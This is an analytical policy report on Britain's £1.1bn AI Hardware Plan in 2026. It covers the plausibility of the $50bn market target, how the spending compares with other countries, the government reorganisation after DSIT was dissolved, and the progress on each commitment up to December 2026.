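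Data rules work in Britain's favour. In Civo's survey, 43% of respondents said their AI work must be within UK jurisdiction, and BT is aiming its service at customers with such requirements. But an American company's data centre in Britain may satisfy a rule about where data is kept. Only customers who also want to avoid American law need a non-American provider, and 58% of respondents said they were concerned about their AI provider's legal jurisdiction.

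British cloud providers are at a disadvantage in offering the best models. They can all offer open-weight models, but they need the developer's permission to offer proprietary ones such as Anthropic's. A bank that wants those models for its programmers has little reason to move to a British cloud that doesn't have them.

A backup is often cheaper protection than moving. In the example, a standby model that cost £10,000 a year and halved the damage from a shutdown would be worth £12,500 a year, so it would pay for itself without the £300,000 move. This may be why two-thirds of Red Hat's respondents had an exit strategy but so few of Civo's had left. The backup could run on a British cloud, but providers such as Civo and Argyll would get much less business from it than from customers who moved entirely.

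## Is £1.1bn enough to matter?

The AI Hardware Plan is far too small to affect the world's supply of AI chips, and it does not explain how Britain would earn the $50bn a year ministers talked about. But it could pay for itself with a small fraction of that sum if it helped one or two companies win large private customers.

### Was the $50bn a target?

Ministers offered the $50bn as an illustration. Both Kendall and the press release said "if Britain could secure just 5%" of the AI chip market, and neither gave a date for reaching that share. The plan's own goals have no numbers. They include building "globally competitive" companies and anchoring "a growing share" of valuable AI hardware work in Britain.

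Some coverage made the $50bn figure sound firmer. The day before the plan came out, Stan described the government as "aiming to build a £37B chip industry". That is the same sum at the exchange rate of about $1.34 to the pound used in The News International's *UK launches $1.5 billion AI plan focused on supercomputing, chip development* (2026).

### Which market is worth a trillion dollars?

The government applied the same figure to two different markets on the same day. It said in the hardware plan that the semiconductor industry "as a whole" would be worth over $1 trillion by 2030, and in the press release that AI chips alone would reach $1 trillion in the early 2030s.

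The two forecasts are compatible. The consultancy McKinsey made the first in 2022. CST used it in its 2025 advice and added that AI chips would account for more than half of the total by 2030, growing at about 30% a year. An AI chip market worth $500bn in 2030 would pass $1 trillion in 2033 if it kept growing at that rate. But on these figures, 5% of the AI chip market in 2030 would be worth about $25bn, half the sum ministers quoted.

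But the McKinsey forecast was already out of date when the government published the plan. Six days earlier, WSTS, an industry body that collects chip sales figures, had forecast total sales of $1.51 trillion for 2026 alone (WSTS, *Global Semiconductor Market Surges Beyond USD 1.5 Trillion in 2026*, 2026). By the start of December, it expected $1.80 trillion in 2026 and $2.60 trillion in 2027 (EconoTimes, *WSTS Sees Global Semiconductor Sales Near $2.6 Trillion in 2027*, 2026). A few days later, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade announced the first chip contracts and repeated that the global industry would be worth "$1 trillion by 2030".

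The market for AI chips now looks likely to reach $1 trillion sooner than ministers said. The research firm Gartner (2026) expects AI data centres to account for 36.5% of chip revenue in 2026, or about $570bn, and more than 53% by 2030. It forecasts total chip sales of $1.94 trillion in 2027. Even if sales stopped growing after that, 53% would be just over $1 trillion.

This is less of an opportunity for Britain than it seems, because most of the recent growth comes from memory chips, and British companies sell very few of them. Gartner expects memory revenue to nearly quadruple in 2026, partly because prices have risen so much, while revenue from all other chips grows by 22%. Memory prices could fall again. CST counts memory as part of the AI chip market. If memory made up half of a $1 trillion market, British companies would need 10% of the other half to earn $50bn.

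### How far is Britain from £37bn?

The UK government's study of the semiconductor sector, published on the same day as the plan, estimates that specialised chip companies earned £10.6bn in Britain in 2024/25. In the press release, ministers said this would reach about £14bn in 2030 on current trends, or about £17bn with high growth. The $50bn is for the early 2030s, so the table also extends both trends to 2033.

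| | British chip revenue a year | How many times larger is £37bn? |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | £10.6bn | 3.5 |
| 2030, current trends | About £14bn | 2.6 |
| 2030, high growth | About £17bn | 2.2 |
| 2033, current trends continued | About £16.5bn | 2.2 |
| 2033, high growth continued | About £22.6bn | 1.6 |

Even this comparison makes the $50bn look easier to reach than it is, because the sector's revenue includes chips for cars, phones and factories, whereas the $50bn is for AI chips only. The sector would have to grow by about 17% a year to reach £37bn from all kinds of chip by 2033.

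The sector has been growing much more slowly. Revenue at companies counted in both 2022/23 and 2024/25 rose from £9.6bn to £10.3bn, or about 3.6% a year. The other £0.3bn comes from companies not counted before, some of which already existed. At 3.6% a year, the sector would earn about £12.6bn in 2030, so growth would have to speed up to reach even the £14bn forecast. The high forecast also dates back to the previous study, which gave a range of £13bn to £17bn for 2030, according to techUK (2024).

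The press release also slightly overstated revenue growth. It gave growth of 9% for revenue and 7% for employment, but the study gives 7% for revenue and 9% for employment.

Chip companies are more optimistic. Almost half of the 54 that answered the study's survey expected to grow by more than 20% a year for the next three years. Start-ups can grow that fast because they begin with little revenue. Companies founded in 2024 and 2025 and those in ChipStart, a government programme for new chip companies, together earned only about £23m, or 0.2% of the sector's total.

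Britain had about 1.8% of world chip revenue in 2025, so a 5% share of the AI market would be a large increase. Its share of the whole chip market has probably fallen since. If British revenue grew by 6% in 2026 while world sales reached $1.80 trillion, its share would drop to about 0.8%, mainly because of higher memory prices, even if no British company did worse.

Ministers' promise of "tens of thousands" of jobs is consistent with the $50bn (£37bn) in revenue. At its current revenue per worker, the sector would need about 57,000 people to earn that much, roughly 41,000 more than it employs now. But the sector already expects a shortage of workers even if it grows much more slowly, so those jobs may be hard to fill.

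### What are other governments spending?

Nearly all of the UK plan's £1.1bn is due to be spent by early 2030, which is about £275m a year, or £4 per person. The table compares this with public programmes elsewhere, using rough 2026 exchange rates and spreading each total evenly over the programme's planned life.

| Programme | Public money | Per year | Per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Hardware Plan | £1.1bn over about four years | £275m | £4 |
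| Canada's Sovereign AI Compute Strategy | C$2bn over five years | About £215m | £5 |
| IndiaAI Mission | ₹104bn over five years | About £165m | 11p |
| EU budget for the Chips for Europe Initiative | €3.3bn over about five years | About £570m | £1.30 |
| Japan's support for chips and AI | At least ¥10 trillion over about seven years | About £6.8bn | £55 |
| South Korea's AI budget for 2026 | About ₩10 trillion in one year | About £5bn | £100 |

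Canada's strategy of December 2024 is the closest match to the British plan. It pays for public supercomputers and computing time for smaller companies, and supports private data centres. Britain spends slightly more in total and slightly less per person, but its figure doesn't include the Edinburgh supercomputer and the Sovereign AI Fund, which would roughly double it.

Japan and South Korea are trying to do much more than Britain. Japan's money helps build factories for advanced chips, which Britain has decided not to attempt, and includes loan guarantees and investments the state could recover. South Korea's budget covers AI in general, including training and adoption. Both figures show the cost of competing in manufacturing as well as design, but they don't show that Britain is spending too little on chip design.

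The EU figure is low because national governments pay for most European chip subsidies. Germany alone promised €5bn (about £4.3bn) towards one factory in Dresden, almost four times Britain's entire plan. The better-known €43bn figure for the EU's Chips Act includes both public and private money.

American technology companies spend far more. In February 2026 Amazon told investors it expected to invest about $200bn (roughly £150bn) that year. That total includes warehouses and other equipment, but at that rate Amazon spends £1.1bn in less than three days. Goldman Sachs's five-year forecast for Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet implies an average of about $265bn per company per year.

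### Why the money may be too little

The British government will be a tiny buyer of AI chips. Its £400m for specialised chips is about £100m ($134m) a year, less than 0.025% of Gartner's forecast for spending on AI data-centre chips in 2026. An order of that size won't lower prices or persuade a foundry to build more capacity. It will also do little to help a British start-up get memory sooner, and Gartner expects memory to remain scarce in 2027.

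The budget is also small compared with the cost of developing chips. By CST's estimates, £1.1bn would cover the design and manufacture of seven to ten leading-edge chips, and CST wanted 50 new products. Most of the money is for a supercomputer.

In the sector study, companies said that other countries offer better terms. Some said Irish grants could cut the cost of expanding a chip team by up to 25%. Manufacturers complained that British support concentrates on research and leaves them to find the much larger sums they need for production. These companies would benefit from bigger subsidies, so they are not neutral, but the table supports what they say about the size of the gap with Asia.

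In *Powering Tomorrow* (2026), TechWorks, a trade body for the British chip industry, similarly says that companies often find existing innovation funding too small, short-term and fragmented. The plan addresses part of this by linking grants, testing and purchases, but it can't make up for the difference in scale.

### Why a small order could still matter

The best argument for the plan is that it can help British companies without moving the market. TechWorks says that companies without a first customer struggle to prove their products, earn revenue and attract investment. To help them, the government needs to buy only enough hardware for one convincing installation.

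Chip design suits this approach better than manufacturing. A few million pounds can get a design company to its next prototype, but a government that pays a tenth of the cost of a $20bn factory needs somebody else to pay the rest before it can be built. Experts consulted for the sector study thought Britain's best opportunities in AI were in areas such as inference chips, optical links and power electronics, where companies can compete "on capability rather than capital intensity".

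The plan would also need only a little of the $50bn (£37bn) to justify its cost. Suppose it added £1bn a year to British chip revenue, less than 3% of that sum. The sector currently has £10.6bn of revenue and £7.5bn of gross value added, which is what remains after paying suppliers. At the same ratio, £1bn of revenue would add about £700m to the economy. The government collects a little over a third of national income in tax, so it would receive about £250m a year and recover the £1.1bn in four to five years.

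That calculation is optimistic, because many of the engineers would otherwise have paid tax on other well-paid jobs in Britain. But it leaves out the supercomputer's value to researchers, who would benefit from a good machine even if every British chip company failed.

It is harder to tell how much of any extra £1bn the government could take credit for. If Fractile or OLIX becomes a large company, most of the credit may belong to its engineers and private backers.

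### What would settle the argument?

Total British chip revenue will be a poor guide to the plan's effect. It could pass £17bn in 2030 because Arm sold more of its own processors, whether or not the £400m for specialised chips had helped. It could also stay near £14bn while one start-up was just beginning to win large orders.

The timing of those orders will be more useful. The first British chips are due to start work in the supercomputer in early 2028. If Fractile or OLIX signs a large private customer before then, it probably didn't need the government to prove its product. Supporters will have a strong case if Lumai, which has raised much less, wins private orders worth several times its government contract after researchers publish good results from the machine. That case would be stronger still if the new customers said those results had persuaded them.

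The sceptics will be right if public bodies are still the main buyers of British AI chips a couple of years after the first installation. They would also have a good case if the chips worked well but the companies couldn't get enough memory or foundry capacity to fill private orders, since a first customer can't fix a supply shortage.

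## Who is delivering the plan, and how much had been done by December 2026?

The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade has run most of the AI Hardware Plan since July 2026, when a new prime minister broke up DSIT. By 8 December the government had announced the first chip contracts, more than three months late, and was on schedule with student bursaries. Ministers had announced no cuts to the plan. They said they had "delivered" more than £300m of investment in six months, but most of that is money the government has promised or set aside. The government has not published how much it has spent.

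### Who took over from DSIT?

Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July and confirmed within two days that he was dissolving DSIT. Starmer, Kendall and the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, who had each announced parts of the plan at London Tech Week, all left their posts. Kanishka Narayan, DSIT's AI minister, was promoted to a joint post in the business department and the Cabinet Office. He attends cabinet but is not a full member.

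The official fact sheet, the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), does not name the supercomputer, the chip contracts or the Sovereign AI Fund. Narayan's list of duties in the UK government's *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP* is more useful, because it puts the AI Research Resource, semiconductors and Sovereign AI in his business role. The table combines the two with an internal document reported in Computer Weekly's *Will digital government recover from DSIT breakup?*

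| Department | Main duties it took from DSIT |
|---|---|
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade | AI Research Resource, semiconductors, Sovereign AI, AI Growth Zones, and oversight of UKRI and ARIA |
| Cabinet Office | AI strategy, AI Security Institute, use of AI in the public sector |
| Digital, Culture, Media and Sport | Online safety, telecoms, digital identity, Government Digital Service |

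Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, is responsible for the supercomputer, its chips and the Sovereign AI Fund, and Narayan is the minister directly in charge of them. Early reports that AI had moved to the Cabinet Office were correct about AI strategy but not about hardware.

The government's announcements have made it unclear who is delivering the plan. Reynolds's department announced the chip contracts, but the Cabinet Office announced the investment in Fractile and published the £300m claim. At the end of July, the call for organisations to host the supercomputer still described DSIT as leading the project.

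The business department also took over the Investment Security Unit, which reviews foreign takeovers on national security grounds, from the Cabinet Office. If an American company tried to buy Fractile, the same department would be reviewing the sale while also being Fractile's customer and overseeing a fund that owns some of its shares. That could help officials understand what Britain would lose, but the department would also have to balance several interests.

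Lord Vallance, who was science minister under Starmer, chairs a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. The taskforce is meant to drive overall AI strategy, so it could influence the hardware plan without running it.

### Was it a good idea to break up DSIT?

Burnham's government argued that technology underpins every industry and public service rather than being a separate sector, so the work belongs in the departments that can use it. This makes some sense for the hardware plan, which is largely a policy for building up companies. The business department already dealt with trade and had links to the British Business Bank, and it can now follow a chip start-up from a research grant to its first export order.

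DSIT had weaknesses too. Gavin Freeguard, a specialist in digital government, listed low morale, "perpetual restructuring" and slow progress in important areas of policy (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*).

Writing for the Institute for Government, a think tank, Thomas welcomed the reorganisation's stronger centre in *Burnham is right to create an Office of the Prime Minister*, but Dunlop called the break-up of DSIT a mistake in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*. She pointed out that DSIT had only just recovered from the disruption of its creation in 2023, and that reorganising departments can cost hundreds of millions of pounds in new IT, pay changes and lost productivity. Costs on that scale would exceed the £146.8m of chip contracts.

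Dunlop also criticised the division of responsibility for AI between departments. The government's Incubator for AI, which is helping to develop the AI tutors for schools, is now part of the culture department. Narayan is responsible for AI in the public sector but works in neither the culture department nor the Department for Education, so a decision about the tutors could involve three departments.

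Others worried more about time. One member of the House of Lords warned that "12 months is an eternity in AI", according to City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’*. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the parliamentary committee that oversaw DSIT, said the departments taking on its work might not have the capacity for it (Trendall, 2026, *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*). A consultant who works with the government told Ball that he didn't expect to get anything done before September or October. Even Times Higher Education's *DSIT’s demise need not be a disaster* noted that merged departments take years to settle down.

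On 22 July the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee asked Reynolds for details of budget transfers and ministers' responsibilities, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter to the Secretary of State relating to recent changes* (2026).

The late chip contracts are consistent with these warnings, but the reorganisation may not be the only cause. Negotiations with three young companies could also have taken longer than planned. DSIT was already missing deadlines before Burnham arrived, including the June start date for the AIRR cloud contract. Some work continued through the change, such as the Sovereign AI Fund's investment in OLIX, which was announced in August.

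### From "sovereign capability" to "reindustrialisation"

In June, Kendall wrote in the plan's foreword that Britain would build "sovereign capability" in the technologies that matter most for AI. She defended the plan in similar terms when she left government, saying Britain needed "greater leverage and sovereign control" (Young (2026), in *Liz Kendall exits government as her tech department faces the axe*).

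Burnham, by contrast, used his first speech outside Downing Street to promise to reindustrialise Britain, "using public procurement to back British industry", as Computer Weekly's *Kanishka Narayan takes on AI sovereignty in Burnham cabinet* reported. Within a week, Narayan told the Financial Times that this drive centred on building AI chips at home, according to The News International's *Britain bets on chips to power its AI ambitions* (2026). In both of its December announcements about the plan, the government presented it as part of reindustrialisation.

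The two aims overlap. The June plan already included jobs and industrial growth, and ministers still talk about control. In October Narayan said Britain could not "afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas" (HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026)).

However, the new aim is harder for this plan to meet. A design company with 100 engineers in London could give Britain a valuable alternative supplier while doing almost nothing for a former industrial town. The plan pays for no chip factory, so "building AI chips at home" mostly means designing them in Britain.

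The first contracts also went to companies in London, Bristol and Oxford. The Cabinet Office named South Wales, the North East and central Scotland when it described Britain's established industrial clusters in December. Two later additions are closer to those clusters: £9.8m for the AIRR Foundry in Durham and £18m for a chip design academy in Edinburgh. Together they are worth less than a fifth of the combined value of the first three contracts. Both are at universities and will help people design and test chips, but not manufacture them in large numbers.

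### Did the new government cut anything?

Burnham scrapped his predecessor's digital ID scheme in his first week, Ball reported. The hardware plan survived, and in December ministers still gave its total as £1.1bn.

In October the new Chancellor, John Healey, announced funding beyond the June plan, including another £60m for the £500m Sovereign AI Fund. The same Budget package included an £18m chip design academy in Edinburgh. The academy will give researchers across the UK access to commercial design software and help them get prototypes made and tested, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Edinburgh to host £18m UK Advanced Chip Design Academy*. It is unclear how the academy will fit with the plan's £12m doctoral training centre, since both are meant to train chip designers.

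### Was £300m really "delivered"?

The Cabinet Office made the £300m claim on 8 December, exactly six months after the plan came out. EconoTimes' *Britain Says AI Hardware Support Topped £300 Million Since June* (2026) pointed out that the government did not show which sums make up the total. The table lists every relevant sum in the announcement except £3m for schools, which probably comes from the skills budget.

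| Item | Sum | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Chips from Fractile, OLIX and Lumai | £146.8m | Contracts announced on 6 December |
| Semiconductor skills | £48m | Budget for several years, partly in use |
| Research into energy-efficient computing | £35m | Calls for research proposals |
| Scaling Inference Lab expansion | £25m | Budget, raised from £20m on 8 December |
| Hardware security research | £18m | Budget, with a new lab announced on 8 December |
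| AIRR Foundry | £9.8m | Budget announced on 8 December |
| **Public money with a published sum** | **£282.6m** | |
| Amazon cloud credits | Up to £25m | Private offer to chip design companies |
| **Total including Amazon** | **Up to £307.6m** | |

The public sums fall £17.4m short of £300m. Amazon's credits would close the gap, and the government describes the wider plan as "public and private investment". But the credits are free computing offered by an American company, and may cost Amazon well below £25m to provide. They also encourage British chip designers to use an American cloud, although ministers say the plan will reduce Britain's reliance on overseas technology.

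The government has also bought shares in the chip companies Fractile and OLIX since June but has not said how much it paid. If those shares cost at least £17.4m, the total would reach £300m without Amazon.

Alternatively, the £300m may leave out the "further measures" that Narayan announced the same day. The other public items come to £229.8m, so the government would need more than £70m of share purchases to pass £300m, or more than £45m if it counted Amazon's credits. That is possible, but a lot for a fund that normally invests £1m to £10m at a time, unless the British Business Bank made a much larger investment.

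The £300m total is therefore plausible, but "delivered" is the wrong word for most of it. Students have received bursaries and companies have received investment, though the government has not published a total for either. Researchers receive no money from a funding call until they win a grant. Fractile and OLIX have not delivered any chips, and the government may not have to pay until they do. If the £300m includes the budgets announced on 8 December, ministers counted some money as delivered on the day they announced it.

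The chip contracts are still real progress. They make up just over half of the six-month total of £282.6m, and a company can show a signed order to investors before it receives any cash. But the government announced them only two days before the £300m claim.

Some of the achievements also started before the plan. The Cabinet Office listed Callosum among the companies the government had backed since June, but the plan had already described Callosum as the Sovereign AI Fund's first investment. The Scaling Inference Lab also predated the plan. Of the 700 students with bursaries, about 300 were from the 2025–26 academic year, which was nearly over when ministers published the plan.

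### What happened to each commitment?

In June, the government gave public dates for only three of its main commitments. The bursaries are on time, the first chip contracts were late, and the supercomputer is not due until 2030. Ministers set no deadlines for the rest, so it is hard to say whether those are late.

In the table, "not listed" means the measure was missing from the Cabinet Office's December account of what the government had done. Work on it may still be under way.

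| Commitment in June 2026 | Promised date | Position on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| £750m supercomputer | 2030 | Call for hosts closed in August, no site announced |
| £150m advance purchase of chips | Summer 2026 | £146.8m of contracts announced on 6 December |
| £250m for further specialised chips | None | Not listed, planned for the supercomputer's second phase |
| AI Hardware Innovation Programme, up to £100m | None | £35m of research calls, which may be part of it |
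| Scaling Inference Lab, at least £20m | None | In use, expansion budget raised to £25m |
| Hardware security, £18m | None | Secure Hardware Lab announced, with lowRISC to run it |
| Semiconductor Catapult | None | Not listed |
| Foundry network | None | Work with India and other partners on supply chains, no network named |
| Student bursaries | 300 in 2025–26, 400 in 2026–27, 500 in 2027–28 | 700 students, matching the first two years |
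| More work in schools | None | £3m programme due to start in January 2027 |
| Doctoral training centre, £12m | None | Not listed by name |
| Support for 500 PhD students, £20m | None | Not listed |
| Apprenticeship review and partnership with Arm | None | Not listed |
| Playground Global fund, up to £150m | None | Not listed |
| Priority for compute in the Sovereign AI Fund | None | Investments in Fractile and OLIX, £60m added to the fund |
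| Openings in the National Cloud Infrastructure Programme | None | Not listed |
| Export finance and help with licences | None | Not listed |

Apart from the chip contracts, the clearest progress is in programmes that already existed, such as the bursaries, the testing lab and the Sovereign AI Fund. Officials can expand a working programme faster than they can set up a new one. The most important gap in the list is the Playground fund, the second-largest item in the plan. Start-ups that missed out on the chip contracts may need its money most.

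The AIRR Foundry is an addition to the June list, and some of the same start-ups could use it without waiting for the new supercomputer.

The next step with a set date is the schools programme in January. The UK Electronic Skills Foundation, a charity, will run it and aims to reach at least 30,000 students and 1,500 teachers. The funding works out at about £100 per student, enough to introduce teenagers to electronics but not to train them as chip designers.
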